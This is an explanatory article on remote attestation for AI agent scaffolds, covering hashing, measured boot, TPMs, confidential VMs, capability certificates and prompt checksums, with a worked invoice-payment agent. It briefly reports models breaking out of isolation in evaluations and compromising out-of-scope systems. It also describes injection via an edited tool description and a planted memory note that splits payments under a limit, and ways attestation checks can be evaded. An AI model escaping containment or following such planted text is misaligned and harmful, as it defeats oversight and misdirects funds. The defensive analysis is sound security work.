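# Remote attestation of AI agent scaffolds

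## What an agent scaffold is and how remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence of what software it is running. The distant party checks the evidence before granting something of value, such as a decryption key, a credential or network access. Engineers developed the technique for laptops, routers and cloud servers, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls and controls when the agent stops.

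A language model on its own turns text into more text and cannot open a file or send money. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls the layer that supplies those abilities the "harness" and defines it as the software that mediates between the model and its environment. The definition excludes the model's weights, its training data and whatever the agent works on, such as the codebase that a coding agent edits. For attestation, "scaffold" has to mean this whole layer, since a change anywhere in it can change what the agent does. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the parts that a developer assembles before a run, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that executes them. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the running program keeps reassembling those parts.

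Gertler and his co-authors split the scaffold into eight components: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and logs, and the runtime that handles retries and timeouts. On a benchmark of 50 mobile-app programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The paper also cites preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after its models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. OpenAI found that its production scaffold and system prompt could cut the models' measured propensity to compromise out-of-scope systems by more than 100-fold, relative to its research set-up. The figure comes from the developer and from a single evaluation, but it suggests why an outside party might care which scaffold an agent uses.

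### One turn of an agent

All agents of this kind run a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a developer's own machine. The scaffold puts the user's request into a prompt, along with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

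For example, the scaffold of an agent that pays a company's invoices might consist of a control loop, a system prompt, a configuration file and two tools, `read_invoice` and `send_payment`. The scaffold connects over the network to a model on another firm's servers. The configuration file holds the address of those servers and the largest sum the agent may pay without human approval.

An employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's post. The control loop builds a prompt from the system prompt, the descriptions of the two tools and the employee's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a request to call `read_invoice` on a file. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the text of the invoice to the prompt. On the next pass, the model requests `send_payment` with an amount and an account number. The scaffold compares the amount with the limit in the configuration file and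 makes the payment if it is within the limit. The model then writes a sentence saying that the invoice has been paid. The scaffold runs every tool call, so the model never has direct access to the bank account.

`send_payment` works only with a token, a short-lived credential from an outside payments service. If the service asked for a password before issuing a token, the password would show only that the requester holds it, not that the agent is unaltered. If someone had raised the limit in the configuration file, or rewritten `send_payment` to swap in a different account number, the altered agent would still hold the same password, and the service could not tell it from the original over the network.

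Some of what shapes the agent lies outside the program's code. Bolin explains that in Codex, a configuration file on the user's machine can redirect model requests to another server, replace the default instructions and add third-party tools. The server that hosts the model also sets the order of the prompt's opening items and supplies the system message. The invoice agent is likewise shaped by its configuration file and its hosted model.

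### Hashes, signatures and measured start-up

Attestation identifies software by its hash. A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest; the common SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing one character gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. Two different files with the same digest, called a "collision", must exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find them for a sound hash function. Researchers did find a way for the older SHA-1, which is why *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), a guide to attesting routers and switches, recommends hardware that supports SHA-256. In attestation, a measurement is a digest of software or data that some component takes before the software runs or the data is used.

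Remote attestation also relies on digital signatures. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody altered it on the way, but a valid signature doesn't show that the message is true.

So it isn't enough for the invoice agent to hash its own files and sign the result, because a tampered version could send the digest of the original files with a valid signature. Fedorkow and his co-authors call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem: malicious software on a machine can also stop the machine from reporting that anything is wrong. Checks inside the agent's own process are still useful. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, includes a simulation of such checks. When a request first enters the federation of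 organisations, the simulation compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved values, and refuses the request if anything doesn't match. It does this only once and produces no signed reports. *ATI* notes that a full attestation stack would also measure the binary, the container image and the host, and let a remote party check those measurements.

A program can lie about what it is, so something else must measure it before it runs. In a measured boot, the machine starts with a small piece of code in protected storage. That code hashes the next piece of software and records the digest where later software cannot erase it, then runs that software. The second piece does the same for the third. A typical chain runs from firmware to bootloader to operating-system kernel, and the kernel can then measure applications, including an agent's scaffold. A malicious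 program in the chain can lie about everything that starts after it, but it cannot erase its own digest, which was recorded before it ran.

The record sits in a register that software can change in only one way, through an operation called extend:

```
new register = H(old register || H(component))
```

The sign `||` joins two strings end to end. Let L be the invoice agent's control loop, T the code of its two tools and C its configuration file, and let R0 be the known value that the register holds after a restart. (The system prompt would be a fourth component and works the same way.) The machine measures the three in order:

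```
R1 = H(R0 || H(L))
R2 = H(R1 || H(T))
R3 = H(R2 || H(C))
```

R3 is a single digest that depends on all three. Suppose that someone replaces the tools T with an altered version T*:

```
R2* = H(R1  || H(T*))
R3* = H(R2* || H(C))
```

Unless H produces a collision, H(T*) differs from H(T) because T* differs from T. R2* therefore differs from R2, and R3* differs from R3 even though the configuration file is unchanged.

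Order matters as well. If the machine measures the configuration file before the tools, it computes

```
Q2 = H(R1 || H(C))
Q3 = H(Q2 || H(T))
```

Q3 could equal R3 without a collision only if the two final inputs were identical. All digests have the same length, so Q2 would have to equal R2 and H(T) would have to equal H(C). That would require the tools and the configuration file to be identical, but they are different.

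An attacker who has started the altered tools might try to restore the register's expected value afterwards. The attacker can only extend the register again, which would require a string x such that H(R3* || x) = R3. Finding an input that produces a chosen digest is also infeasible in practice with a sound hash function. A restart would clear the register, but it would also run the protected first piece of code again, and measurement would start over. The register does not capture later changes, so if someone edits the tools in memory an hour after start-up, R3 stays the same.

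Alongside the register, the machine keeps a log with one entry for each measurement. The log is unsigned, but anyone who has it can check it by recomputing the chain of extends and comparing the result with the register. An altered log will give the wrong value. If the register doesn't hold the expected value, the log identifies the component that differs. Many machines need the log because their operating systems start programs in an order that varies from one run to the next. There may then be no single correct final value, so the checking party has to go through the entries one by one.

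### Trusted platform modules and trusted execution environments

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that holds between eight and twenty-four such registers, each large enough for one digest. Software can extend the registers but cannot set them freely. On request, the TPM reads them, adds a number supplied by the checking party, and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip. This signed result is called a quote. By convention, most registers come in pairs, one for code and one for its configuration, so that changing the settings does not alter the code register. Other components take the measurements and send the digests to the chip. Measurement cannot confirm the correctness of the code that takes the first measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues write that everyone who relies on the chain must assume that this code is correct.

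A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects software while it runs. The processor encrypts an area of memory and blocks access to it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and, by design, the machine's owner. The processor also measures what is loaded into the area at launch and can issue an attestation report containing that measurement, signed with a key that the hardware or its firmware protects. An attacker who extracts the key can forge reports. Some TEEs protect only part of one application, while others, called confidential virtual machines (AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX), protect an entire virtual machine with its own operating system. An agent scaffold can run inside a confidential virtual machine with little or no modification.

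Designers often combine the two. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures a small supervising program, the trusted monitor, before the machine launches. As other components load, including the agent's code and its language models, their measurements go into the registers of a virtual TPM, and the monitor holds the reference values to compare them with. When the agent finishes, Omega also measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the earlier measurements in one report. Attestation of the invoice agent could not cover as much, because its model runs on someone else's servers.

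### The parties to an attestation

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary for remote attestation. It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, and it prescribes no protocol. It defines roles, and one organisation may hold several.

| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
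|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The machine that runs the scaffold |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | A checking service that the payments service trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to grant or refuse access | The payments service |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should give | The developer of the scaffold |
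| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the TPM or processor |

The verifier's owner and the relying party's owner each write a policy. The verifier's policy defines which evidence is acceptable. It may require an exact match with one reference value or accept any value from an approved set, such as the last few releases of the scaffold. The relying party's policy defines what the attester is entitled to if the result is good.

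Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into an environment that takes measurements and an environment that is measured. The scaffold is part of the measured environment and must not be able to tamper with the measuring one, because it could then falsify the measurements taken of it.

A challenge to the invoice agent then runs as follows.

1. The scaffold asks the payments service for a token. The service treats every requester as unapproved until it has a result that says otherwise.
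2. The service obtains a nonce from the verifier, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted, and passes it to the agent's machine.
3. The machine has already measured the control loop, tools and configuration at start-up. Its TPM now signs the register values together with the nonce, and the machine returns the signed report and the log.
4. The payments service forwards both to the verifier without interpreting them.
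5. The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, that the nonce is the one it issued, that the log reproduces the register values and that each digest in the log has an acceptable reference value. It signs a result and sends it back.
6. The payments service applies its own policy and either issues the token or refuses.

The last two steps are separate decisions because a system can pass the first and still be refused at the second. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. The payments service is in a similar position. A stranger who downloads the same invoice scaffold and runs it unaltered will produce the same measurements, but should not get a token for this company's account.

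The nonce prevents an attacker from altering the agent and then replaying an earlier good report, but it doesn't show when the files were measured. If the agent started on Monday and requests a token on Thursday, the nonce proves that the TPM signed the report on Thursday, while the digests still describe the files as they were on Monday. To limit the age of the measurements, a verifier needs a separate statement of when the attester took them, and has to trust the attester to report that accurately.

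In this exchange, the payments service sent the evidence to the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model because it resembles an employer contacting a candidate's former workplaces. In the alternative, the passport model, the agent's machine sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to the payments service, as a traveller shows a passport that the authorities issued earlier.

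With a passport, the agent can show one result to several services without involving the verifier in each request. But the result can go out of date before it is used, so it needs an expiry time or a second nonce from the relying party. With a background check, the payments service can ask for an appraisal when the request comes in, but it has to contact the verifier to do so. The service may also see the raw evidence, which can reveal a good deal about the agent's machine. In mixed arrangements, a service can act as its own verifier or hand the result back to the attester for use elsewhere.

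### The argument for granting access

Granting access when a measurement matches is a practice older than AI agents. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which proposes an attestation system for agents on shared supercomputers, traces it to work by Sailer and colleagues that tied attestation to the enforcement of access-control policy. Other researchers soon wanted evidence of more than code identity. Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting higher-level properties of programs, and Kil and colleagues argued that a practical scheme must cover how a program behaves while running as well as how it started. Proposals for AI agents now also base access on matching measurements. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy for managing the identities of AI systems, suggests including an agent's full set of tools in the initial measurement. A system that receives the agent's requests could then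 use a single report to verify the agent's identity and confirm that it has exactly the tools it claims to have.

The payments service can conclude from a matching measurement that access may be granted only if six premises are all true. The measurement can match even when one of them is false.

1. **The measurement covers everything in the scaffold that shapes its actions.** For the invoice agent that means at least the control loop, both tools, the system prompt and the configuration file. If the machine did not measure the configuration file, someone could raise the payment limit and every digest would still match.

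2. **An altered scaffold could not have produced the evidence.** A tampered invoice agent would gladly send the original's digests if it could get them signed. This premise rests on the hardware, on the secrecy of its keys and on the code that takes the first measurement.

3. **The reference value stands for reviewed code.** A digest tells its reader nothing about what the program does. Somebody has to have read the source code and to have good grounds for believing that the approved digest belongs to the program built from it; a build process that others can repeat bit for bit is one way to get such grounds.

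4. **The requester is the measured scaffold.** The report describes some scaffold on some machine. The token must go to that scaffold, and not to another program that has passed the challenge along to it and returned the answer as its own.

5. **Nothing relevant has changed since.** The machine measured the agent before it ran, and the token will be in use some time afterwards. In between, the agent may have loaded a new tool or rewritten part of its own configuration.

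6. **The reviewed code acts acceptably.** The scaffold carries out what a language model proposes, and the model responds to whatever text it receives, including the text of the invoices. *Who Governs the Machine?* adds what it calls the composition problem: tools that are each legitimate may together allow something that nobody approved, such as the export of confidential data.

If all six hold, the payments service may issue the token.

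## What has to be included in the measurement

A machine can hash any file it stores. But an agent also depends on software running on other machines, and some of its own files change too often for anyone to approve every version. At least nine parts of the invoice agent can affect a payment, and the first premise holds only if the measurement accounts for all of them.

| Part | Can the agent's machine hash it? | Who controls it | When it changes |
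|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Yes | The scaffold's developer | At each release |
| Libraries and interpreter | Yes | Outside maintainers, though the developer picks the versions | With each update or security fix |
| Tool code | Yes, if the tool runs locally | The developer or a tool vendor | At each release |
| Tool descriptions | Yes | The developer, or the server that offers the tool | Whenever someone rewords them |
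| System prompt | The template in advance, the completed text only at run time | The developer and the company that uses the agent | Often, as people tune the agent |
| Configuration | Yes | The company | When the company changes a setting |
| Memory | Yes, but there is no approved value to compare it with | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | During every session |
| Model weights | Only if the model runs locally | The model's provider | When the provider decides |
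| Remote services | No, only their address and public description | The operator of each service | At any time, without notice |

The control loop compares each amount with the payment limit, so anyone who removes that comparison has to alter the loop. But the loop runs on an interpreter and calls libraries that other people maintain. An altered networking library could replace the account number after `send_payment` had passed it on. Measuring libraries also helps when they are unaltered but flawed. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) gives the example of log4j, a Java logging library. In certain versions, an attacker who could get text into the logs could make the program run code of the attacker's choice, a flaw that became public in 2021. A digest would not have revealed the flaw, but once it was known, a verifier could have used the digest to identify machines still running those versions.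 The simplest way to cover all this code is to package the loop, the interpreter and the libraries as one image and hash it.

The system prompt is harder to measure because the scaffold completes it at run time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping prompts under version control, but its sample template contains a placeholder where the scaffold inserts the list of tools. A hash of the template doesn't cover that list, so the tools need their own digest.

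Credentials should stay out of the configuration file, because the company replaces them regularly and each replacement would change the digest.

### Why text belongs in the measurement

The tool descriptions in the prompt are ordinary sentences, but the model relies on them to decide which tool to call and what arguments to supply. Suppose the description of `send_payment` tells the model to use the account number on the invoice. Someone who can edit the description adds a sentence saying that all suppliers have moved to a shared account and giving its number. A model that follows the new description will request payments to that account, and the control loop will allow them because the amounts are within the limit. The loop, the interpreter, the tool code and the configuration file are unchanged, so their digests are too.

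Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, explains that tool definitions and user messages are both sequences of tokens inside the model, and nothing in the computation keeps them apart. Editing a tool's description can therefore redirect the agent as effectively as editing its code.

The model might also ignore the added sentence. The digest would still change, as it would for a corrected comma, so someone has to read every edit before the verifier will accept the new value.

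Often the developer doesn't have the text of the tool descriptions. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a server offer tools to an agent and send it their descriptions. To include these descriptions in the measurement, the scaffold has to hash the text it receives.

### Capability-bound certificates

Zhou proposes a certificate that ties an agent's identity to its model and tools, meant to prevent what the paper calls silent capability escalation. For example, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its existing credentials stay valid. Measuring the program doesn't detect the change, because the binary is the same before and after the agent acquires a tool over MCP. Zhou makes this objection to Binding Agent ID, an earlier scheme that ties identity to program code.

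The certificate extends X.509, the format that websites use to prove their identity. It has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The agent, and whoever issued its certificate |
| Public key | The key that the agent uses to sign |
| Model binding | Provider, model name and version |
| Skills manifest | One entry for each tool |
| Trust constraints | The most sensitive class of credential the agent may use, how far it may delegate, which models it may run and how many requests it may make |
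| Reproducibility commitment | How closely a repeat run should match the original output |
| Validity and signature | Start date, end date and the issuer's signature |

Each entry in the skills manifest consists of a tool's identifier, its version, a hash h of its code and its permissions P. The issuer hashes the whole list:

```
H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(id_1, version_1, h_1, P_1), ..., (id_n, version_n, h_n, P_n)}))
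```

The function `canonical` turns the list into a single agreed string of bytes. When the agent requests access at time t, the same calculation on its current tools gives H(t), and access requires H(t) = H_cert. The verifier also checks the chain of signatures, the trust constraints and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

The invoice agent's manifest would have two entries. Rewriting `send_payment` changes its h, widening its permissions changes its P, and adding a tool makes the list longer. In each case H(t) no longer equals H_cert and the agent loses access. The agent also loses access if someone removes a tool, because H(t) must equal H_cert, even though the agent can now do less than its certificate allows.

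Zhou tested seven attacks on a pipeline of five agents that called Claude models. The certificate checks caught five of them, including an added tool, a tool with replaced code and a switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Haiku 4.5. Other parts of the framework caught the remaining two, which involved altered logs and output that the declared model had not produced. There were no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs with 630 tool calls. But the five attacks that the certificate checks caught all changed something the certificate records, so the test provides little evidence about changes to things the certificate leaves out.

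The certificate has no field for the invoice agent's control loop or system prompt, so someone could delete the comparison with the payment limit, or the prompt line that tells the agent to hold invoices from new suppliers, without changing H(t). A tool description in a separate file is also unmeasured, since h covers only the source code of an open-source tool. The payments service would need a measurement of the loop and the prompt as well as the certificate.

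### Capability set and runtime context

Zhou deliberately leaves an agent's runtime context out of the measurement. The paper distinguishes this context, which influences what the agent chooses to do, from the capability set, which determines what it can do. The capability set consists of the model, the tool definitions and the permissions. It rarely changes, and any change should require fresh authorisation. The runtime context includes the conversation, the user's instructions and the agent's memories, and it changes with every interaction. If the measurement included it, each new message from the employee would invalidate the invoice agent's certificate.

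The system prompt is a borderline case. Like the rest of the context, it is text that influences choices, but it belongs in the measurement because the developer writes it and it stays the same across conversations. Several other cases are harder to decide.

Suppose that the invoice agent keeps notes between sessions. A supplier's invoice includes a remark that the supplier's large bills are already approved and that the agent should split them into payments below the limit. The agent saves this as a note. A week later the scaffold loads the note into the prompt, where it can have the same effect as a sentence in the system prompt. *Who Governs the Machine?* lists memory that persists across sessions as one route for indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent will read.

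Zhou's hash excludes memories, so the certificate remains valid. But the first premise covers everything that shapes the agent's actions, which clearly includes the note. The separation holds only in the narrow sense that the note gives the agent no new ability, since the agent could always have sent several small payments. Zhou's framework handles such cases with a signed log of interactions. When Zhou checked the log against recorded injection attacks, it could help an investigator find where the planted text had entered but did not stop the attacks.

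Hashing the memory would not solve this, because the agent rewrites the file every day and nobody can approve its contents in advance. The report could still include the digest as a record for later investigation, much as Omega includes the user's input. The developer could also restrict what the memory may hold. If the control loop stores only supplier names and invoice dates in fixed fields, there is no field for a planted sentence. Measuring the loop also covers this restriction, because the loop enforces it.

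A skill file packages written instructions with scripts, and the agent loads it when a task calls for it. A skill file for foreign invoices might contain a currency-conversion script and a page on when to use it. If the manifest covers only the script, or the company excludes the page as context because it is text, anyone can rewrite the page without changing the measurement. The safe choice is to count the whole file as part of the capability set and hash every byte, although correcting a spelling mistake then requires a new certificate.

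For a closed-source tool, there may be no code to hash. Suppose the company replaces its own `read_invoice` with a vendor's online text-recognition service. Zhou then sets h to the hash of the tool's public description, meaning its name, its version and the format of its inputs and outputs. The vendor or an intruder can change the program on the vendor's servers so that it returns a different account number, without changing the description or h. Zhou acknowledges the gap and suggests replaying earlier requests to see whether the answers have changed. The manifest also has no field to show what kind of hash h is, so a relying party can't tell from the manifest whether h is the hash of a program or only of a description.

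The invoice agent's hosted model has the same weakness, because the certificate identifies it only by provider, name and version. The check caught the switch to Claude Haiku 4.5 because the certificate listed a different model. It would not catch a provider that served a different model under the same name.

Other agents can be remote services too. Under Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for verifying delegation between agents, points out that the identities on these cards are self-declared and not backed by attestation. A hash of the card shows only that the declaration is unchanged. The measurement can cover the remote software itself only if its operator supplies separate evidence for the verifier to appraise.

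Some tools make the separation almost useless. If the invoice agent had a tool for running shell commands, its capability set would include nearly everything its user account can do on the machine. Zhou calls such capabilities unbounded and notes that knowing an agent can execute code isn't enough to predict what code it will execute. The manifest would be accurate, but almost everything that matters to the payments service would depend on the runtime context.

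### The Agentic JWT checksum

Goswami's *Agentic JWT* had already proposed a hash that includes the prompt. It builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens to software, and on the JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for those tokens. Agents in one application may share its credentials, which prevents a service from distinguishing between them. *Agentic JWT* therefore identifies each agent by a hash of its prompt template, its configuration, and the name, parameter list and description of each tool. A small library in the agent's process recalculates this hash before each token request, and the authorisation server compares it with the registered value. A separate hash covers the application's code.

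*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) specifies how to calculate the measurement. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working paper and not a standard, and it offers two levels of coverage for tools. The default shallow level hashes only a tool's name, description and parameters, so developers can revise the code without registering the agent again. The optional deep level also hashes the tool's source code.

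The two proposals therefore miss different changes to the invoice agent:

| Change | Zhou's manifest hash | Goswami's checksum, shallow | Goswami's checksum, deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence in the description of `send_payment` | Changes only if the description is in the hashed source | Changes | Changes |
| `send_payment` rewritten to swap the account number | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Line deleted from the system prompt | Same | Changes | Changes |
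| Limit check removed from the control loop | Same | Same | Same |
| Planted note in memory | Same | Same | Same |
| New code on a tool vendor's server | Same | Same | Same |

The application checksum in the 2025 paper could reveal the missing limit check, but the token request in the 2026 draft has no parameter for it. Both schemes also rely on software running alongside the agent to report its current state accurately, which concerns the second premise.

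Placeholders are also a problem, because the checksum covers the template, while the model receives a prompt that the scaffold has filled with user input and tool output. Goswami concedes that legitimate substitutions are hard to distinguish from injected instructions. Goswami proposes hashing the fixed template and allowing only substitutions that follow approved rules, but has yet to test this across a range of real situations. The full experimental results are also left to a later publication.

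### Canonical serialization

Both schemes hash structured data, and the same data can take many forms on disk. These two lines describe the same settings:

```
{"limit": 500, "temperature": 0}
{"temperature":0.0,"limit":500}
```

Two programs can write the same settings with different ordering, spacing and ways of writing zero, and SHA-256 then gives two unrelated digests. An agent with the approved settings would therefore fail the check. Canonical serialization prevents this with rules that give each piece of data exactly one string of bytes, which both sides then hash.

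The rules also have to make clear where each value ends. If a program joined the payment limit and the number of retries without a separator, a limit of 500 with 12 retries would give `50012`, and so would a limit of 5001 with 2 retries. An attacker could then raise the limit about tenfold without changing the digest.

Zhou sorts the tools and encodes them in CBOR, a compact binary format. Goswami's draft requires RFC 8785, a standard for canonical JSON, but its sample code uses Python's ordinary JSON function with sorted keys, which puts spaces after commas and colons where RFC 8785 allows none. The code also uses different field names from the written specification, such as `prompt` instead of `prompt_template`. A developer who follows the text and one who copies the code will compute different checksums for the same agent.

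In addition to serialization, the draft requires normalization, which removes differences that supposedly don't matter. It strips blank lines and the spaces at either end of each line from prompts, and comments and formatting from source code. If the agent and the server don't normalize prompts identically, their checksums won't match, and the draft lists this as the most common cause of a mismatch.

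Each of these steps assumes that the discarded material cannot affect the agent. That is reasonable for a program that only an interpreter reads, but less so for anything that a model reads. If the system prompt contains a nested list in which an exception applies to one rule, moving the exception to the left margin could make it apply to every rule, but the checksum would stay the same because only the indentation changed. In skill files, the model may read the script along with the instructions, so an instruction hidden in a comment could reach it without changing even the deep checksum. Sorting the tools by name hides changes in their order, which may affect how the model responds. Hashing the exact bytes is safer for text that goes to a model.

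### Broad and narrow measurements

A broad measurement catches more changes, but harmless changes also cause more failed checks. Goswami notes that an agent has to register again whenever its prompt, tools or configuration change, and expects developers to automate the process. If the build system registers whatever it produces, a match shows only that the agent came from that system, so someone still has to review the changes.

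Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a tenth of a millisecond. That is a trivial amount of computation, but if each operation reflects an update to one tool, the company also has 520 updates to review, and a busy reviewer may start approving them without reading them.

A narrower measurement reduces this burden by ignoring some changes. Shallow checksums ignore some changes to tool code, and Zhou suggests wildcards that accept any compatible version of a tool, such as all later releases in the 2.x series. A wildcard entry can't also require a single code hash, so whoever publishes the tool's next version decides what code runs.

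The company can avoid some of the trade-off by measuring the parts separately. If the report gives separate digests for the program image, the prompt and the tool descriptions, a new prompt changes only its own digest. The verifier can then set a different rule for each part, such as accepting only one program image but any prompt that the finance department has signed. The signed evidence can state simple settings directly instead of hashing them individually. If it gives the payment limit as a number, the verifier can accept any limit up to 500, whereas a digest would only let it check for an exact match.

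More detailed evidence also discloses more. In the basic form of Zhou's scheme, the verifier needs the entire manifest to recompute the hash, which may reveal to another company which proprietary tools an agent uses. A more private version lets the agent prove selected facts about its certificate without revealing the rest. Verification then takes about 14 milliseconds instead of 0.1, a small delay compared with the 50 to 500 milliseconds of a typical MCP call.

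## Evidence rooted in hardware

Zhou's and Goswami's schemes both rely on software that reports the agent's state, and anyone who controls the machine can replace that software as easily as they can replace the agent. Neither scheme can therefore establish the second premise, that an altered scaffold could not have produced the evidence. Forgery becomes much harder if a chip protects and signs the measurements. The difficulty depends on which chip signs, what it has measured and who has access to the machine.

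### Three ways to host the invoice agent

The company could run the invoice agent on an ordinary Linux server with a TPM. The measurements taken at start-up end with the kernel, and Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues from there. Before loading a file that IMA's policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to a log and extends one of the TPM's registers. If the agent's control loop is a Python script, the kernel measures the interpreter as a program, but the interpreter opens the script as ordinary data, so a policy that covers only programs and libraries would miss the loop. The policy has to cover every file the scaffold reads, including the system prompt and the configuration.

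Keylime is an open-source system that collects and checks this kind of evidence. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa et al., 2026) describes its four parts. A program on the attested machine gathers the IMA log and obtains quotes from the TPM. Keylime calls this program the Agent, but it has nothing to do with AI. A registrar establishes which TPM is signing the quotes. It confirms that the attestation key, which signs them, belongs to the same chip as the endorsement key, which the TPM's manufacturer can certify. A verifier appraises the evidence and sends a revocation notice if the machine fails. Administrators manage the machines with a command-line tool. The payments service could subscribe to the notices and cancel the invoice agent's token when one arrives.

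Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments on Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates caused uncompromised machines to fail attestation. The experiments also revealed five weaknesses that let attackers escape detection by IMA. Dynamically generated policies reduce both problems.

The TPM's registers don't record later changes in memory, so an administrator who controls the kernel could alter the running invoice agent without being detected. The verifier therefore has to trust the server's administrators, but the payments service may have no reason to trust them.

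With a confidential virtual machine, the verifier doesn't have to trust the host's operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. A cloud company runs the chip, Intel or AMD secures it, and the customer controls the data. The processor measures only what the virtual machine contains at launch, so software inside the machine has to measure anything loaded later, usually with a virtual TPM.

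Another arrangement, the AWS Nitro Enclave, is a small virtual machine that a customer splits off from a larger one in Amazon's cloud. It has no storage or network connection of its own and communicates only with the larger machine, which forwards its traffic. Amazon's virtualisation system measures the enclave's image and signs separate digests of the kernel and the application with a key that Amazon certifies. The company's own administrators cannot log in to the enclave, so it protects the invoice agent from them. It gives much less assurance to a verifier who distrusts Amazon, since Amazon designed the system, operates it and certifies the key.

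| | TPM with IMA and Keylime | Confidential virtual machine | AWS Nitro Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence covers | Firmware, kernel and every file in IMA's policy | The machine's initial contents, plus whatever the software inside measures | The enclave's image |
| Who signs | The TPM | The processor | Amazon's virtualisation system |
| Whom the verifier has to trust | The TPM's maker and the server's administrators | The chipmaker and whoever wrote the privileged software inside | Amazon |
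| Whom it keeps out | People who can change files but not the kernel | The host's operator, except for physical attacks | The company's administrators |

The company might be tempted to put only `send_payment` in an enclave and leave the rest of the agent outside. Sasaki and colleagues warn about this kind of split. If a malicious program calls a genuine enclave, the enclave's attestation can still succeed, because it covers only the code inside. An altered control loop could pass any account number to the genuine `send_payment`. Their own system, PRA-TLS, uses a TPM and IMA to measure the calling program as well, but it assumes that no attacker can modify the Linux kernel after start-up. Putting the whole scaffold inside avoids the problem. (Proof-of-Guardrail, a design that measures only a fixed wrapper around the agent, accepts the split deliberately.)

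### Omega's chain of evidence

Omega, the system from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, extends the evidence from a confidential virtual machine to the agent's model and the chip that runs it. It combines AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with its own confidential mode. Large models need a GPU, but a confidential virtual machine encrypts only the main processor's memory, so the host could read the model's weights and results on an ordinary GPU. To use Omega, the company would have to replace its hosted model with one it can run itself. Omega could then hash the weights, which the certificate in the previous section could identify only by name.

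SEV-SNP allows software inside one virtual machine to run at different privilege levels. The processor enforces them with the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and which levels may use it. Omega has three levels:

- The trusted monitor has the highest privilege and contains the virtual TPM.
- The platform software and the orchestrator come next. The platform software operates the GPU and the storage, while the orchestrator starts agents and checks their tool calls against a policy.
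- The agents and the model service have the lowest privilege. An agent has no direct network access, so a call to `send_payment` has to go through the orchestrator.

An altered invoice agent could therefore not reach the virtual TPM to change its own measurement.

The evidence builds up in this order:

1. The processor measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform software. Start-up continues only if the digest of each matches its reference value.
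3. The platform software requests an attestation report from the GPU. It checks the GPU's identity, firmware version and confidential mode, and opens an encrypted channel to it. The GPU rejects requests that arrive outside the channel.
4. A user sends a nonce. The platform software creates a new key pair and asks the processor for a report that includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the public key.
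5. The user checks this report, the GPU's report and the measurements from the virtual TPM. The user then completes the key exchange and encrypts later requests with the shared key.

If M is the measurement of the trusted monitor, the report in step 4 has this form:

```
report = Sign(processor's key, M || nonce || H(GPU report) || H(public key))
```

The hash of the GPU's report prevents the host from pairing a genuine processor report with a report from another GPU. The hash of the public key ties the encrypted connection to the measured machine. Without this second hash, the host could substitute its own public key and read or alter everything the user sent, even if every measurement were correct.

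### Differential attestation

Omega rejects the simpler design of giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine, because such a machine takes about 18 seconds to boot, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary virtual machine, and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 on one host. In a simulation of 10,000 agents handling a million prompts over twelve hours, the simpler design had a median scheduling delay of 1.8 seconds, but one request in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds. The usual attestation report would also cover each machine as a single image, so a verifier could not separate the model supplier's contribution from the agent developer's.

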